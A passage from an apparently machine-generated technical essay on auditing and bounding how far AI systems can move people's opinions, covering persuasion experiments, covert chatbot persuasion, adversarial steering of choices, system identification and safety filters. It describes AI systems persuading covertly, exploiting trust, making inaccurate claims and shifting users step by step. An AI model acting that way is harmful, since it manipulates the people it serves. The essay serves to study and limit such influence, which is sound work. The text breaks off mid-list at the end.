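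Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from the steepest change observed between policies. This is harder with people than in a simulation because β depends on how the same person's path differs under two policies, and an experiment can show only one of those paths. Trying more policies also exposes people to some that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

Sudden conversions violate the smoothness assumption. Suppose a reader stays at 0.3 until they read an article stronger than 0.80, which moves them to 0.9. Comparing feeds whose strongest articles are at 0.70 and 0.79 would give an estimate of zero for β. Raising the strongest article from 0.79 to 0.81 moves the reader by 0.6, which is thirty times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as the step across the threshold shrinks, so no finite β exists.

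Mahrous and Di Pietro's definition of sensitivity works better for conversions, because it limits how many outcomes change rather than how far each person moves. If readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, raising the strongest article by 0.02 converts 4% of readers. The old limit would then lose at most four percentage points of coverage. The auditor would still need to know how the thresholds are distributed.

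### Conversations and returning users

The 2025 theory covers open-loop plans, in which the AI fixes its inputs in advance. A chatbot chooses each message after reading the user's last reply, which can give a small policy change a much larger effect. Suppose the unanchored reader at 0.3 sees only articles at 0.3. Switching to articles at 0.4 can never move them past 0.4. But if the feed always shows an article 0.1 above the reader's current opinion, they reach 0.8 after fifty articles.

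The 2026 work extends the method to policies that react. It measures a policy change as the largest difference between the two policies' inputs in any state, and its β generally grows exponentially with time. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the method achieved 99.8% coverage against a target of 90%. Coverage was 87.2% with recalibration but no enlargement, and 66.8% with a single calibration. None of the three methods hit an obstacle. The theory assumes that the starting state and the policy fully determine what follows, so it doesn't account for the influence of friends, news or chance.

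Applying it to a chatbot would also require a measure of distance between messages that reflects how differently they affect people. Adding the word "not" hardly changes a message's length or vocabulary but can reverse its meaning.

Cherenson and Panagou add two features that would be useful if the method were applied to people. Each class of robot has its own sensitivity coefficients, and a platform could similarly set wider margins for more susceptible groups. If no new margin meets the constraints, the system returns to its original cautious one.

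Robots start fresh on each mission, but a platform's users return with preferences that earlier policies have shaped. If a platform limits the change in each user's opinion to 0.15 per round, measured from the start of that round, four rounds could move someone by 0.60. Restoring the original policy would not necessarily restore that person's original preferences.

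## How far experiments have moved people

An auditor who doesn't know how susceptible people are can still look at how far researchers have already moved them. Those results set a lower bound on the reachable set but no upper bound.

Most trials report an average effect, measured against a control group. Sampling error aside, at least one person must have moved as far as the average. On a scale of 100 points, where nobody can move further than 100, an average effect of m also means that the share of people who moved by more than t points is at least

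(m − t)/(100 − t).

The largest average shift in opinion below is 26.5 points, so at least 18% of those participants moved by more than 10 points. The average does not show how far the most susceptible people moved, because everyone may have moved by 26.5 points, or about a third may have moved by 80 and the rest not at all.

### Steering choices with a learned model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested on real people the kind of steering that the earlier sections treat in theory. They fitted a model of human responses, trained an AI "adversary" to steer that model, and then used the adversary on new participants.

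In one experiment, people repeatedly chose one of two squares, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, and its goal was to make people prefer one of them. To predict people's responses, it used a neural network trained on the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose its target square 70% of the time. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when people would probably choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one.

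The adversary did better against the neural network than against people, getting it to choose the target 76.4% of the time. A prediction based on the network would therefore have overstated the adversary's effect on people, perhaps partly because the two groups of participants differed. A poor response model can also make people look harder to steer than they are. When an adversary was trained against a standard learning algorithm instead, it got the human-trained network to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

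In the second task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and could not see the responses. The 139 participants averaged 11.7 errors over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The third task was an investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each investment to pay back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously until people trusted it, then repaid less. Another, trained to equalize earnings, narrowed the gap between the players. In all three tasks, the adversary steered people's choices within a short game, but their preferences may not have changed.

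Other researchers later modeled how people combine an AI's advice with the explanation attached to it. They moved people's decisions towards chosen targets by altering the explanations, and people often noticed nothing odd.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. In political conversations, the persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. On a 100-point scale, this added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-weight models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues think these gains are probably a minimum, because the method chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

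### What one conversation can do

The response-model test was part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked with an AI for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points more than the control condition. The best combination of model, instructions, training and personalization moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. To keep chance from inflating the estimate, the researchers picked the best combination on one part of the data and measured its effect on another.

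Searching across policies thus raised the lower bound on achievable opinion change by more than two-thirds, with the same population and the same length of conversation. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be persuasive. In the most persuasive versions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate. Telling one model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

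*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports somewhat larger average effects. In its first two studies, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, while elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

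One condition restricted the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that limits on message length and speed could shrink the reachable set. The restricted AI followed only one policy, and another might have a larger effect under the same limits.

Trials on voters give a lower bound on the width of the reachable set, because they pushed people in opposite directions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for one of two leading candidates in each of three national elections. The table shows how much the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate differed depending on which candidate the AI argued for.

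| Election | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris: 3.1 points | Trump: 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney: 8.4 points | Poilievre: 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski: 9.5 points | Nawrocki: 6.3 points |

When the AI had to argue without facts and evidence, the effect on support for Poilievre fell from 9.8 points to about 3. All these figures measure stated intentions rather than votes. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

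Other trials measured what people did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition experiment, which had 9,950 participants, a conversation with an AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points across eight strategies, and the most effective strategy let the AI combine all the others. In the fundraising study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus involve little money or risk, so these results are weaker evidence about expensive or risky choices.

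Researchers disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 experiments, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The difference was about three points, which a small study could easily miss.

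### Two policies tried on the same population

Participants in these trials agreed to discuss politics with an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered US voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

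| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

When an AI argued openly, people moved ten times as far as others from the same population did under covert influence. At least a fifth of those who heard the open argument must have given a different answer on the monthly payment because of it. An auditor who had only the covert result might conclude that the chatbot could hardly influence anyone.

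Even the open conversation's effect was not an upper limit. When Velez and colleagues tested the two underlying models with other participants, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

The covert policy was weak partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of their assignment, so rarity was not the whole reason. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

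The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was less inclined to keep using it, each by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. They did not use it significantly less during the trial. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to limit such persuasion, but an AI with other aims might accept losing users.

### Writing assistants

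An AI can also influence people through words they adopt as their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studies an assistant that completes people's sentences with text arguing that social media is good or bad for society. The paper cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

Writing suggestions matter when defining the set of permitted inputs, because a rule against persuasive messages might not cover a suggested half-sentence. A record of the finished text would also not show which arguments came from the writer. Changes in the text are weaker evidence of changed preferences than changes in later opinions, since people may accept a suggestion to save effort.

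### Companion chatbots

Trials of companion chatbots last longer than most persuasion experiments, and the effects they measure are small or hard to attribute. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or human relationships among 183 participants. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

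With 183 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.29 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have missed an effect almost as large as that of the open conversation about basic income. Effects may also have differed between people in ways the average doesn't show. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others.

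*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed chatbot users for four weeks. On average, they became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, and the paper lists holidays and the change of season as possible causes. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's behavior and gives firmer evidence that a design choice can change how people feel about the AI itself.

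In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the person from a survey, and a third had neither. People's sense of closeness to the AI and their view of its competence changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had, but personalization affected how they sought advice and shared information. The study had somewhat fewer participants than it needed to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalization on closeness.

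### Social media feeds

The experiments closest to the case of the news reader are those that change people's feeds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two on Facebook and Instagram, both published in 2023. Researchers showed people less content from politically like-minded sources in one experiment and fewer reshared posts in the other. Neither change made opinions less polarized.

Other changes to ranking did have an effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a trial that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Hostility towards the other party rose when the extension moved up posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes, and fell when it moved them down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386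 social media users and reports that polarization can fall without a loss of engagement.

Each trial tested a different rule for choosing posts, so the null results don't conflict with the positive ones. The browser-extension trial is the most informative for bounding influence, because it moved people in both directions with posts already in circulation. The Facebook and Instagram results count against a simple averaging model in which like-minded sources have a large weight, since under that model removing some of those sources should have moderated people's views. The results are compatible with strong anchors, or with a change in exposure too small to matter.

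### Why an average understates reach

An average combines people who respond differently. In the basic-income trial, the open conversation moved people who had supported the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22. The two clusters in the multi-turn persuasion study differed far more. A bound on how far people can be moved has to hold for the more susceptible people.

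The average effect of one policy also doesn't show how far an AI could move people by treating them differently. Suppose one message moves only half the population, by 20 points, and another moves only the other half, also by 20. Each message has an average effect of 10 points, but an AI that matched messages to people would achieve an average of 20.

Matching messages to individuals has so far made them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their demographic details. This increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched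 ones.

The small gain shows that these models made little use of this information. People may still respond to different arguments, because the models may have failed to predict which argument would work on whom. Testing whether people differ would require trying several arguments on each person, much as Dezfouli's adversary adjusted its rewards to each player's past choices.

### Dose and persistence

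Most of these trials lasted one session, so they provide little evidence of what an AI could do over months. Within a conversation, more content is associated with more persuasion. Across 13 groups in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Other differences between the groups may explain part of this association.

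The best evidence on whether more persuasion over several weeks moves people further is a null result. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities each person would give the covert chatbot to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group moved no further. The effect also didn't grow over the eight weeks. However, this compares roughly two brief mentions with one, and both are far less exposure than daily argument.

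How quickly a shift fades also matters, since an AI can build on whatever is left:

| Experiment | Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Opinions of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | Views of candidates | Over a month | About a third |
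| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same, fundraising study | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The 14% is the share of the shift that remained when the researchers surveyed 2,782 people again, after it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). If 60% of a shift vanished every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. Part of the shift therefore seems to fade slowly, if at all, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

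The fading in these follow-ups could occur whether or not people are anchored to their first opinions. In the anchored reader's model, a shift disappears completely once the feed stops. An unanchored reader who goes on to read other articles would also lose most of it, because each new article overwrites part of the old influence. The two models imply very different long-run limits, so data that fit both leave those limits uncertain.

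These trials also don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, because none of them repeated open persuasion on the same issue with the same people for months. Ten conversations would move a person by 19 points if each left behind a further 1.9, but by only 1.9 if each just renewed the same shift.

### Which preferences have moved

The evidence is strongest for stated opinions on policies, where the samples are large and several experiments agree. For beliefs about facts, Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. The evidence on choices comes mostly from petitions, small donations and laboratory games.

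Opinions and actions need separate lower bounds on how far AI can move people. In the second petition experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. An auditor who chose the most persuasive AI on one measure and tested it on the other would underestimate how far AI can move people on the second measure.

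Trials that measured only agreement with a policy cannot show whether participants' goals changed or just their beliefs. The most effective conversations relied on factual claims, so many participants may have changed their beliefs about a policy's effects but kept the same goals.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers. The companion trials bear on one of them, short-term wants, and the political trials mostly on another, views about means to an end. None of the effects reported here is a measured change in identity or in lasting values such as security and benevolence. Values may be harder to move, but an eight-week trial with a survey about basic income could not show that. These trials did not measure values, so for now the experimental lower bound on how far AI can move them is zero.

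## The data an upper bound would require

More trials can raise the lower bound on how far AI can move people, but they don't establish an upper bound. Suppose researchers pick 59 messages at random from everything a chatbot might write about a policy, and the most persuasive one moves people by 10 points. They can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of such messages are stronger. But an AI that searches for persuasive messages will send the ones in that 5%.

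An upper bound therefore needs a rule that links the inputs researchers have tried to the ones they haven't. If the news reader's opinion really is a weighted average, a single precise measurement is enough. A supportive article that moves the reader from 0.3 to 0.37 must have a weight of 0.1, and the reachable set for any number of articles follows from that. The difficulty with real people is to establish that the rule has the right form as well as the right numbers. That would take:

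- inputs that vary enough to reveal their effects on every part of the preference state
- repeated measurements of each person, since a survey before and after misses shifts that partly reverse in between
- follow-up after the exposure ends
- a control group, to estimate the baseline
- separate samples of groups that may be more susceptible
- an active search for the strongest influence, which could expose cases that break the rule.

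The design of the follow-up matters, because a shift can fade whether or not people are anchored. Suppose a feed has moved two readers from 0.3 to 0.4, and only the second is anchored, with the weights used earlier. To tell them apart, researchers could keep showing each reader articles at 0.4. The unanchored reader stays at 0.4, while the anchored one falls back towards 0.325.

A control group gives a better baseline for the average than for any one person. In *The AI's Poker Face*, first and second answers correlated at 0.94 among people who didn't talk to an AI, but the typical error in predicting someone's second answer from their first was still about a third of the spread between people.

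### Persistent excitation

Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal how a system responds. A sequence of inputs is persistently exciting of order k if no choice of k weights, other than all zeros, makes the weighted sum zero for every run of k successive inputs. A feed that always shows the same position fails at order 2 because the difference between successive articles' positions is always zero. A feed that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 passes at order 2 but fails at order 3 because every article has the same position as the one two places earlier.

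Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, consider linear systems with n numbers in the state. They prove that an input is certain to reveal everything such a system can do over L steps, whichever controllable system it is and wherever it starts, if and only if the input is persistently exciting of order n + L. With m inputs per step, this takes at least

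(n + L)(m + 1) − 1

steps. To learn the one-step rule for a single opinion and a single input, the minimum is three articles. For a state with ten entries and three inputs, it is 43. Both figures assume exact measurements, so surveys would need many more.

Inputs also have to vary independently of one another. If every article takes the same position on two issues, an auditor can't tell which of the two positions changed a reader's view on the first issue. An AI that later combined the positions differently could have effects that don't appear in the data.

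Some parts of the state may be hard to excite. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), when inputs act directly on only a small part of a system, the data needed to identify the whole system can grow exponentially with the number of entries in the state. Values might be hard to excite for this reason if an AI's messages affect them only through beliefs and habits.

### Why logs from a deployed system fall short

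Platforms hold far more data than any experiment could collect, but they chose the inputs to suit their users. If a feed always shows a reader articles that exactly match their current opinion, the opinion doesn't move, so the weight the reader gives to articles can't be estimated from the logs, however much data they contain.

Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) state the general problem in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. If the input is always a fixed multiple of the state, u = Kx, then, apart from noise, x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) becomes x(t+1) = (a + bK)x(t). We can therefore estimate a + bK from the data, but not a and b separately.

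Real feeds match their users less exactly, and an auditor can use the remaining variation to estimate the weight of an article. Suppose other influences move the reader's opinion by about 0.02 per step, and the auditor wants a standard error of 0.01. The auditor needs about 45 articles if they scatter around the reader's opinion with a standard deviation of 0.3, but 40,000 if the standard deviation is 0.01, even with exact measurements of opinion.

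A platform doesn't need to solve this problem to do well. Vignola and colleagues study a controller that explores briefly and then always acts on its best current estimate. If the errors it can't detect don't worsen its performance, its expected total loss exceeds the optimum by an amount that grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of time. Those errors could still make an audit badly wrong. Suppose the aim is to keep x near zero and there is no penalty for strong inputs. The best policy is then u = −9x both for a system with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 and for one with a = 0.45 and b = 0.05. The two systems behave identically under that policy, but a constant input of 1 would bring the first to 1 and the second only to about 0.09.

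Logs also confound exposure with preference. If people who see supportive articles hold supportive opinions, the articles may have changed their minds, or the feed may have picked articles to match their opinions. Dean and Morgenstern note that ignoring how a recommender selects its data can make estimates inconsistent, meaning that more data doesn't remove the error. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that users also affect which data is collected when they decide what to click.

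Logs often don't contain the inputs. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited a mobile news app whose records covered only some of what users might have seen. The records also lacked the order of recommendations and clicks within a day, so a clicked article might have been recommended only after the click. A single click also reveals too little about a user's current opinion, so *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) estimates where opinions settle, but not the path they take.

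### Natural experiments and randomized feeds

Sometimes an outage, a bug or a new law changes what people see for reasons unrelated to their preferences. These natural experiments reduce the confounding, but the auditor can't choose the input. An outage shows what happens without the feed, which helps establish the baseline but reveals little about the largest effect the feed could have on preferences.

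Random recommendations are better because they break the link between past behavior and the next item. In an example from *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender wrongly infers that two users have the same taste in films, and data from random recommendations correct the mistake. A platform could randomize a small share of its feed and leave the rest unchanged. This would help estimate the response rule, but random articles rarely move anyone's preferences near the edge of the reachable set, so the auditor would still need the rule to calculate that edge.

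Live experiments may also give users a worse service or cause them to leave. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users to reduce the number of such experiments on YouTube Music, where new users choose artists they like. They warn that a model trained on data from one policy often fails to predict behavior under another, so they combined data from several. Their simulator reliably predicted how new versions would perform on the platform's main measures.

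The simulator would be less useful for an audit of influence because it takes the artists that people played most in their first weeks as their true tastes. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that early recommendations affect what people play. If the service had changed someone's taste in those weeks, the simulator would treat the new taste as the original one.

Other simulators let researchers write the response rule themselves. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such platform, meant mainly for exploring chosen phenomena rather than matching real users. An auditor could use it to compute and compare the reachable sets under averaging, biased assimilation and boredom, but not to find out which rule people follow.

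### Language models playing people

A language model can simulate a person reading a message and reporting a new opinion. The most favorable recent evidence for such simulations comes from *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants. In all three experiments on individuals, the simulations matched the human results on whether each treatment had an effect and in which direction. For groups, they got the direction right in five of six comparisons. Because simulations can misjudge the size of an effect, Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to choose which treatments to test on people.

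An upper bound on influence depends on the size of the effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons in which language models tended to overestimate effects. In one, which covered 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulation that tends to overestimate effects still isn't a safe upper bound, because it can miss the messages that work best on people.

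*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides direct evidence of such misses. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post a view and say which replies changed it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models judged whether each reply would do so, and 41% to 46% of their judgments were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. One model missed about 62% of the successful replies. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, although new material was more likely to persuade people. They also agreed with one another more than with people, so agreement between several simulators is weak evidence that they are right.

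Simulated groups can also change their opinions when real groups don't. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, modeled a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real survey records and ran them on six language models. Support among the real panel went from 59.3% to 59.2% during the final deliberation, while support among the agents shifted by up to 18 points. Some panel members may have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the total nearly the same. The agents' initial support was also inaccurate, ranging from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the panel.

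The choice of simulator can change which persuader looks strongest. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, a program that only repeated "this proposition is true" or "false" ranked first or second out of six persuaders when plain language models played the target, but last when the target was a simulator that tracked a network of related beliefs. An automated judge rated that simulator as human-like as real participants (81 and 80 out of 100), but its average error in reproducing individual people's belief changes was 0.143, barely better than a plain model's 0.145.

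Simulations are weakest on the unusually susceptible people who matter most for an upper bound. When two of Jang and colleagues' agents shared an age group, sex, education level and region, they chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) likewise reports that simulated answers cluster around the middle of the scale. More personal data doesn't necessarily help. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), a model received about 127,000 characters on each participant, but its estimates of treatment effects in two experiments were still substantially biased.

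Hullman and colleagues favor statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct a larger set of simulated answers. This gives unbiased estimates of average effects under stated assumptions. But the human sample has to cover the treatments being studied, and there may be no ethical way to collect one for the strongest influence. Some researchers have proposed using simulation in such cases, although its results would be hardest to check there.

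### Studying influence without pushing people to the edge

Researchers could map the edge of a reachable set directly only by pushing people to it, which is not permissible. The harm could last, and researchers have no reliable way to restore people's earlier values. Prior consent isn't enough to justify the experiment if people can't foresee what they will come to want, and later approval isn't enough either, because the experiment may have produced it. Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, and may object to manipulation even when they would accept the result.

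Safer designs are available, but each adds an assumption:

| Design | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Small pushes, with extrapolation to larger ones | The same rule holds for weak and strong influence |
| Different people for different parts of the scale | People whom an AI has moved to a view respond like people who already held it |
| Low-stakes topics on which views are easy to reverse | Susceptibility carries over to topics that matter more |
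| Informed consent and debriefing | Volunteers respond like other users, and debriefing removes what is left of the effect |
| Stopping when someone has moved a set distance | A model can predict how much further they would have gone |

Extrapolation is the riskiest of these. Suppose one reader's opinion moves by 0.1d after they read an article that differs from it by d, and another's moves by 0.1d + 0.5d³. An article 0.1 away moves them by 0.0100 and 0.0105 respectively, a difference no survey could detect. An article 0.7 away moves them by 0.07 and 0.24. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) designs signals for testing a running system while limiting how much they disturb its output. Such signals can identify a system whose form the engineer knows, but they don't show whether that form still holds for larger inputs.

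An AI could also stay within the tested range at every step and still move someone a long way, by always showing articles slightly ahead of their current opinion. To study this without moving anyone far, researchers could measure small responses in people who already hold views all along the scale, and join the results. This method would overstate what is reachable for anchored people, because someone who started at 0.3 is harder to hold at 0.5 than someone who started at 0.5. It would understate what is reachable if being persuaded once makes people easier to persuade again.

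Low-stakes topics reduce the harm, but someone who is easy to persuade about a film may be hard to persuade about religion. In the longest follow-up of policy opinions, part of the shift remained after five to ten months, so researchers also need to test whether shifts are reversible. They can measure opinions again after the debriefing and again months later, instead of assuming that disclosure undoes the effect.

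Requiring consent limits who takes part in persuasion experiments. Participants in the multi-turn persuasion study consented, could stop at any time, received a warning about contentious content and learned afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. People who would refuse such a study may be more or less susceptible than those who accept. An upper bound most needs to cover groups such as children and people in a mental health crisis, but experiments on them are the hardest to justify. An auditor may have to assume these groups are highly susceptible instead of measuring their susceptibility, and accept a wider bound.

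Adaptive experiments could reduce everyone's exposure. Shakouri and colleagues note that choosing each input based on earlier results can identify a particular linear system with less data than using an input designed to work for all such systems. But the resulting model could also help someone manipulate people. The multi-turn study recommends that anyone who uses its methods to optimize persuasion limit the permitted strategies, maintain human oversight and test for deception. Auditors could also publish the effect sizes they find without releasing the messages that produced them.

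## Keeping preferences inside a safe set

If an auditor had enough data to trust a response rule, designers could also use that rule to check each message before the AI sends it. The check needs a safe set, meaning the preference states the person should stay within. Leaving aside who should choose that set, suppose it is the interval from 0.15 to 0.45 for the unanchored news reader.

An article at u takes this reader from x to 0.9x + 0.1u. The next opinion is in the interval if

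1.5 − 9x ≤ u ≤ 4.5 − 9x.

At x = 0.44, the filter therefore allows articles up to 0.54. It blocks a fully supportive article, which would move the reader to 0.496. When x is between about 0.167 and 0.389, every article meets both conditions, so the filter blocks nothing.

Like every interval on this reader's scale, this one is controlled invariant, so when the reader's preference starts inside it, the AI can always choose an article that keeps it there. But some permitted articles would move the preference outside, so the filter is needed to guarantee that it stays inside.

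When the AI intends to show an article outside the allowed range, a common design substitutes the nearest allowed one:

minimize (u − u_intended)², subject to the next state being in the safe set.

If the feed was about to show a reader at 0.44 an article at 0.9, the filter would substitute one at 0.54, which would move the reader to exactly 0.45. At that point the filter allows no article above 0.45, so a feed that always tries to show supportive articles would hold the reader at this ceiling. The click-seeking feed would take a reader from 0.3 down to the floor of 0.15 in seven articles and hold them there. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes the general problem that a filter can create resting points the original controller did not have, some of which attract nearby states.

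### When something else also moves the reader

Suppose friends and events add a push w of up to 0.06 in either direction at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t) + w(t).

The feed can no longer hold the ceiling of 0.45. A reader at 0.45 who gets the largest upward push moves to 0.465 even if the feed shows a fully opposed article. The feed can hold a ceiling c against every push only if 0.9c + 0.06 ≤ c, so the lowest ceiling it can hold is 0.60. If every push is the largest upward one, a reader who starts at 0.3 passes 0.45 by the seventh step whatever the feed shows. Knowing each push in advance wouldn't help, because the feed would already be showing the most opposed article it has.

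The ceiling also depends on what the feed shows when the reader gets close to it:

| Articles shown near the ceiling | Lowest ceiling the feed can hold |
|---|---|
| Fully opposed (0) | 0.60 |
| Mildly opposed (0.3) | 0.90 |
| Matching the reader's opinion | None below 1 |

When nothing else influences the reader, the feed can keep their preference within any interval by showing articles that match their current view. Once the reader's friends push that preference upward, matching articles can't keep it under any limit lower than the top of the scale. To keep it below 0.60, the feed has to show articles that oppose the view the friends are encouraging.

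### The human–AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac set out the general problem as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who controls the person's behavior. The opponent may choose anything that the designers think the person might do. A margin function ℓ(z) gives the distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. Here z is the AI's internal representation of the interaction. The value of a starting state is

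V(z₀) = max over AI policies of the min over human behavior of the smallest ℓ(z_t) at any time t.

The AI tries to make the worst moment of the interaction as good as possible, while the opponent tries to make it as bad as possible. The safe set contains every state with V ≥ 0.

For the news reader, ℓ is the distance to the nearer end of the interval, and the outside pushes are the opponent. Without pushes, the feed can keep the reader's opinion fixed, so V(0.44) is 0.01. With pushes of up to 0.06, the opponent can bring the reader's opinion arbitrarily close to 0.60 from anywhere in the interval. V is therefore −0.15 throughout the interval, and the safe set is empty.

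The safety filter in this framework has three parts:

- The fallback policy tries only to avoid failure.
- The safety monitor checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the AI's intended action.
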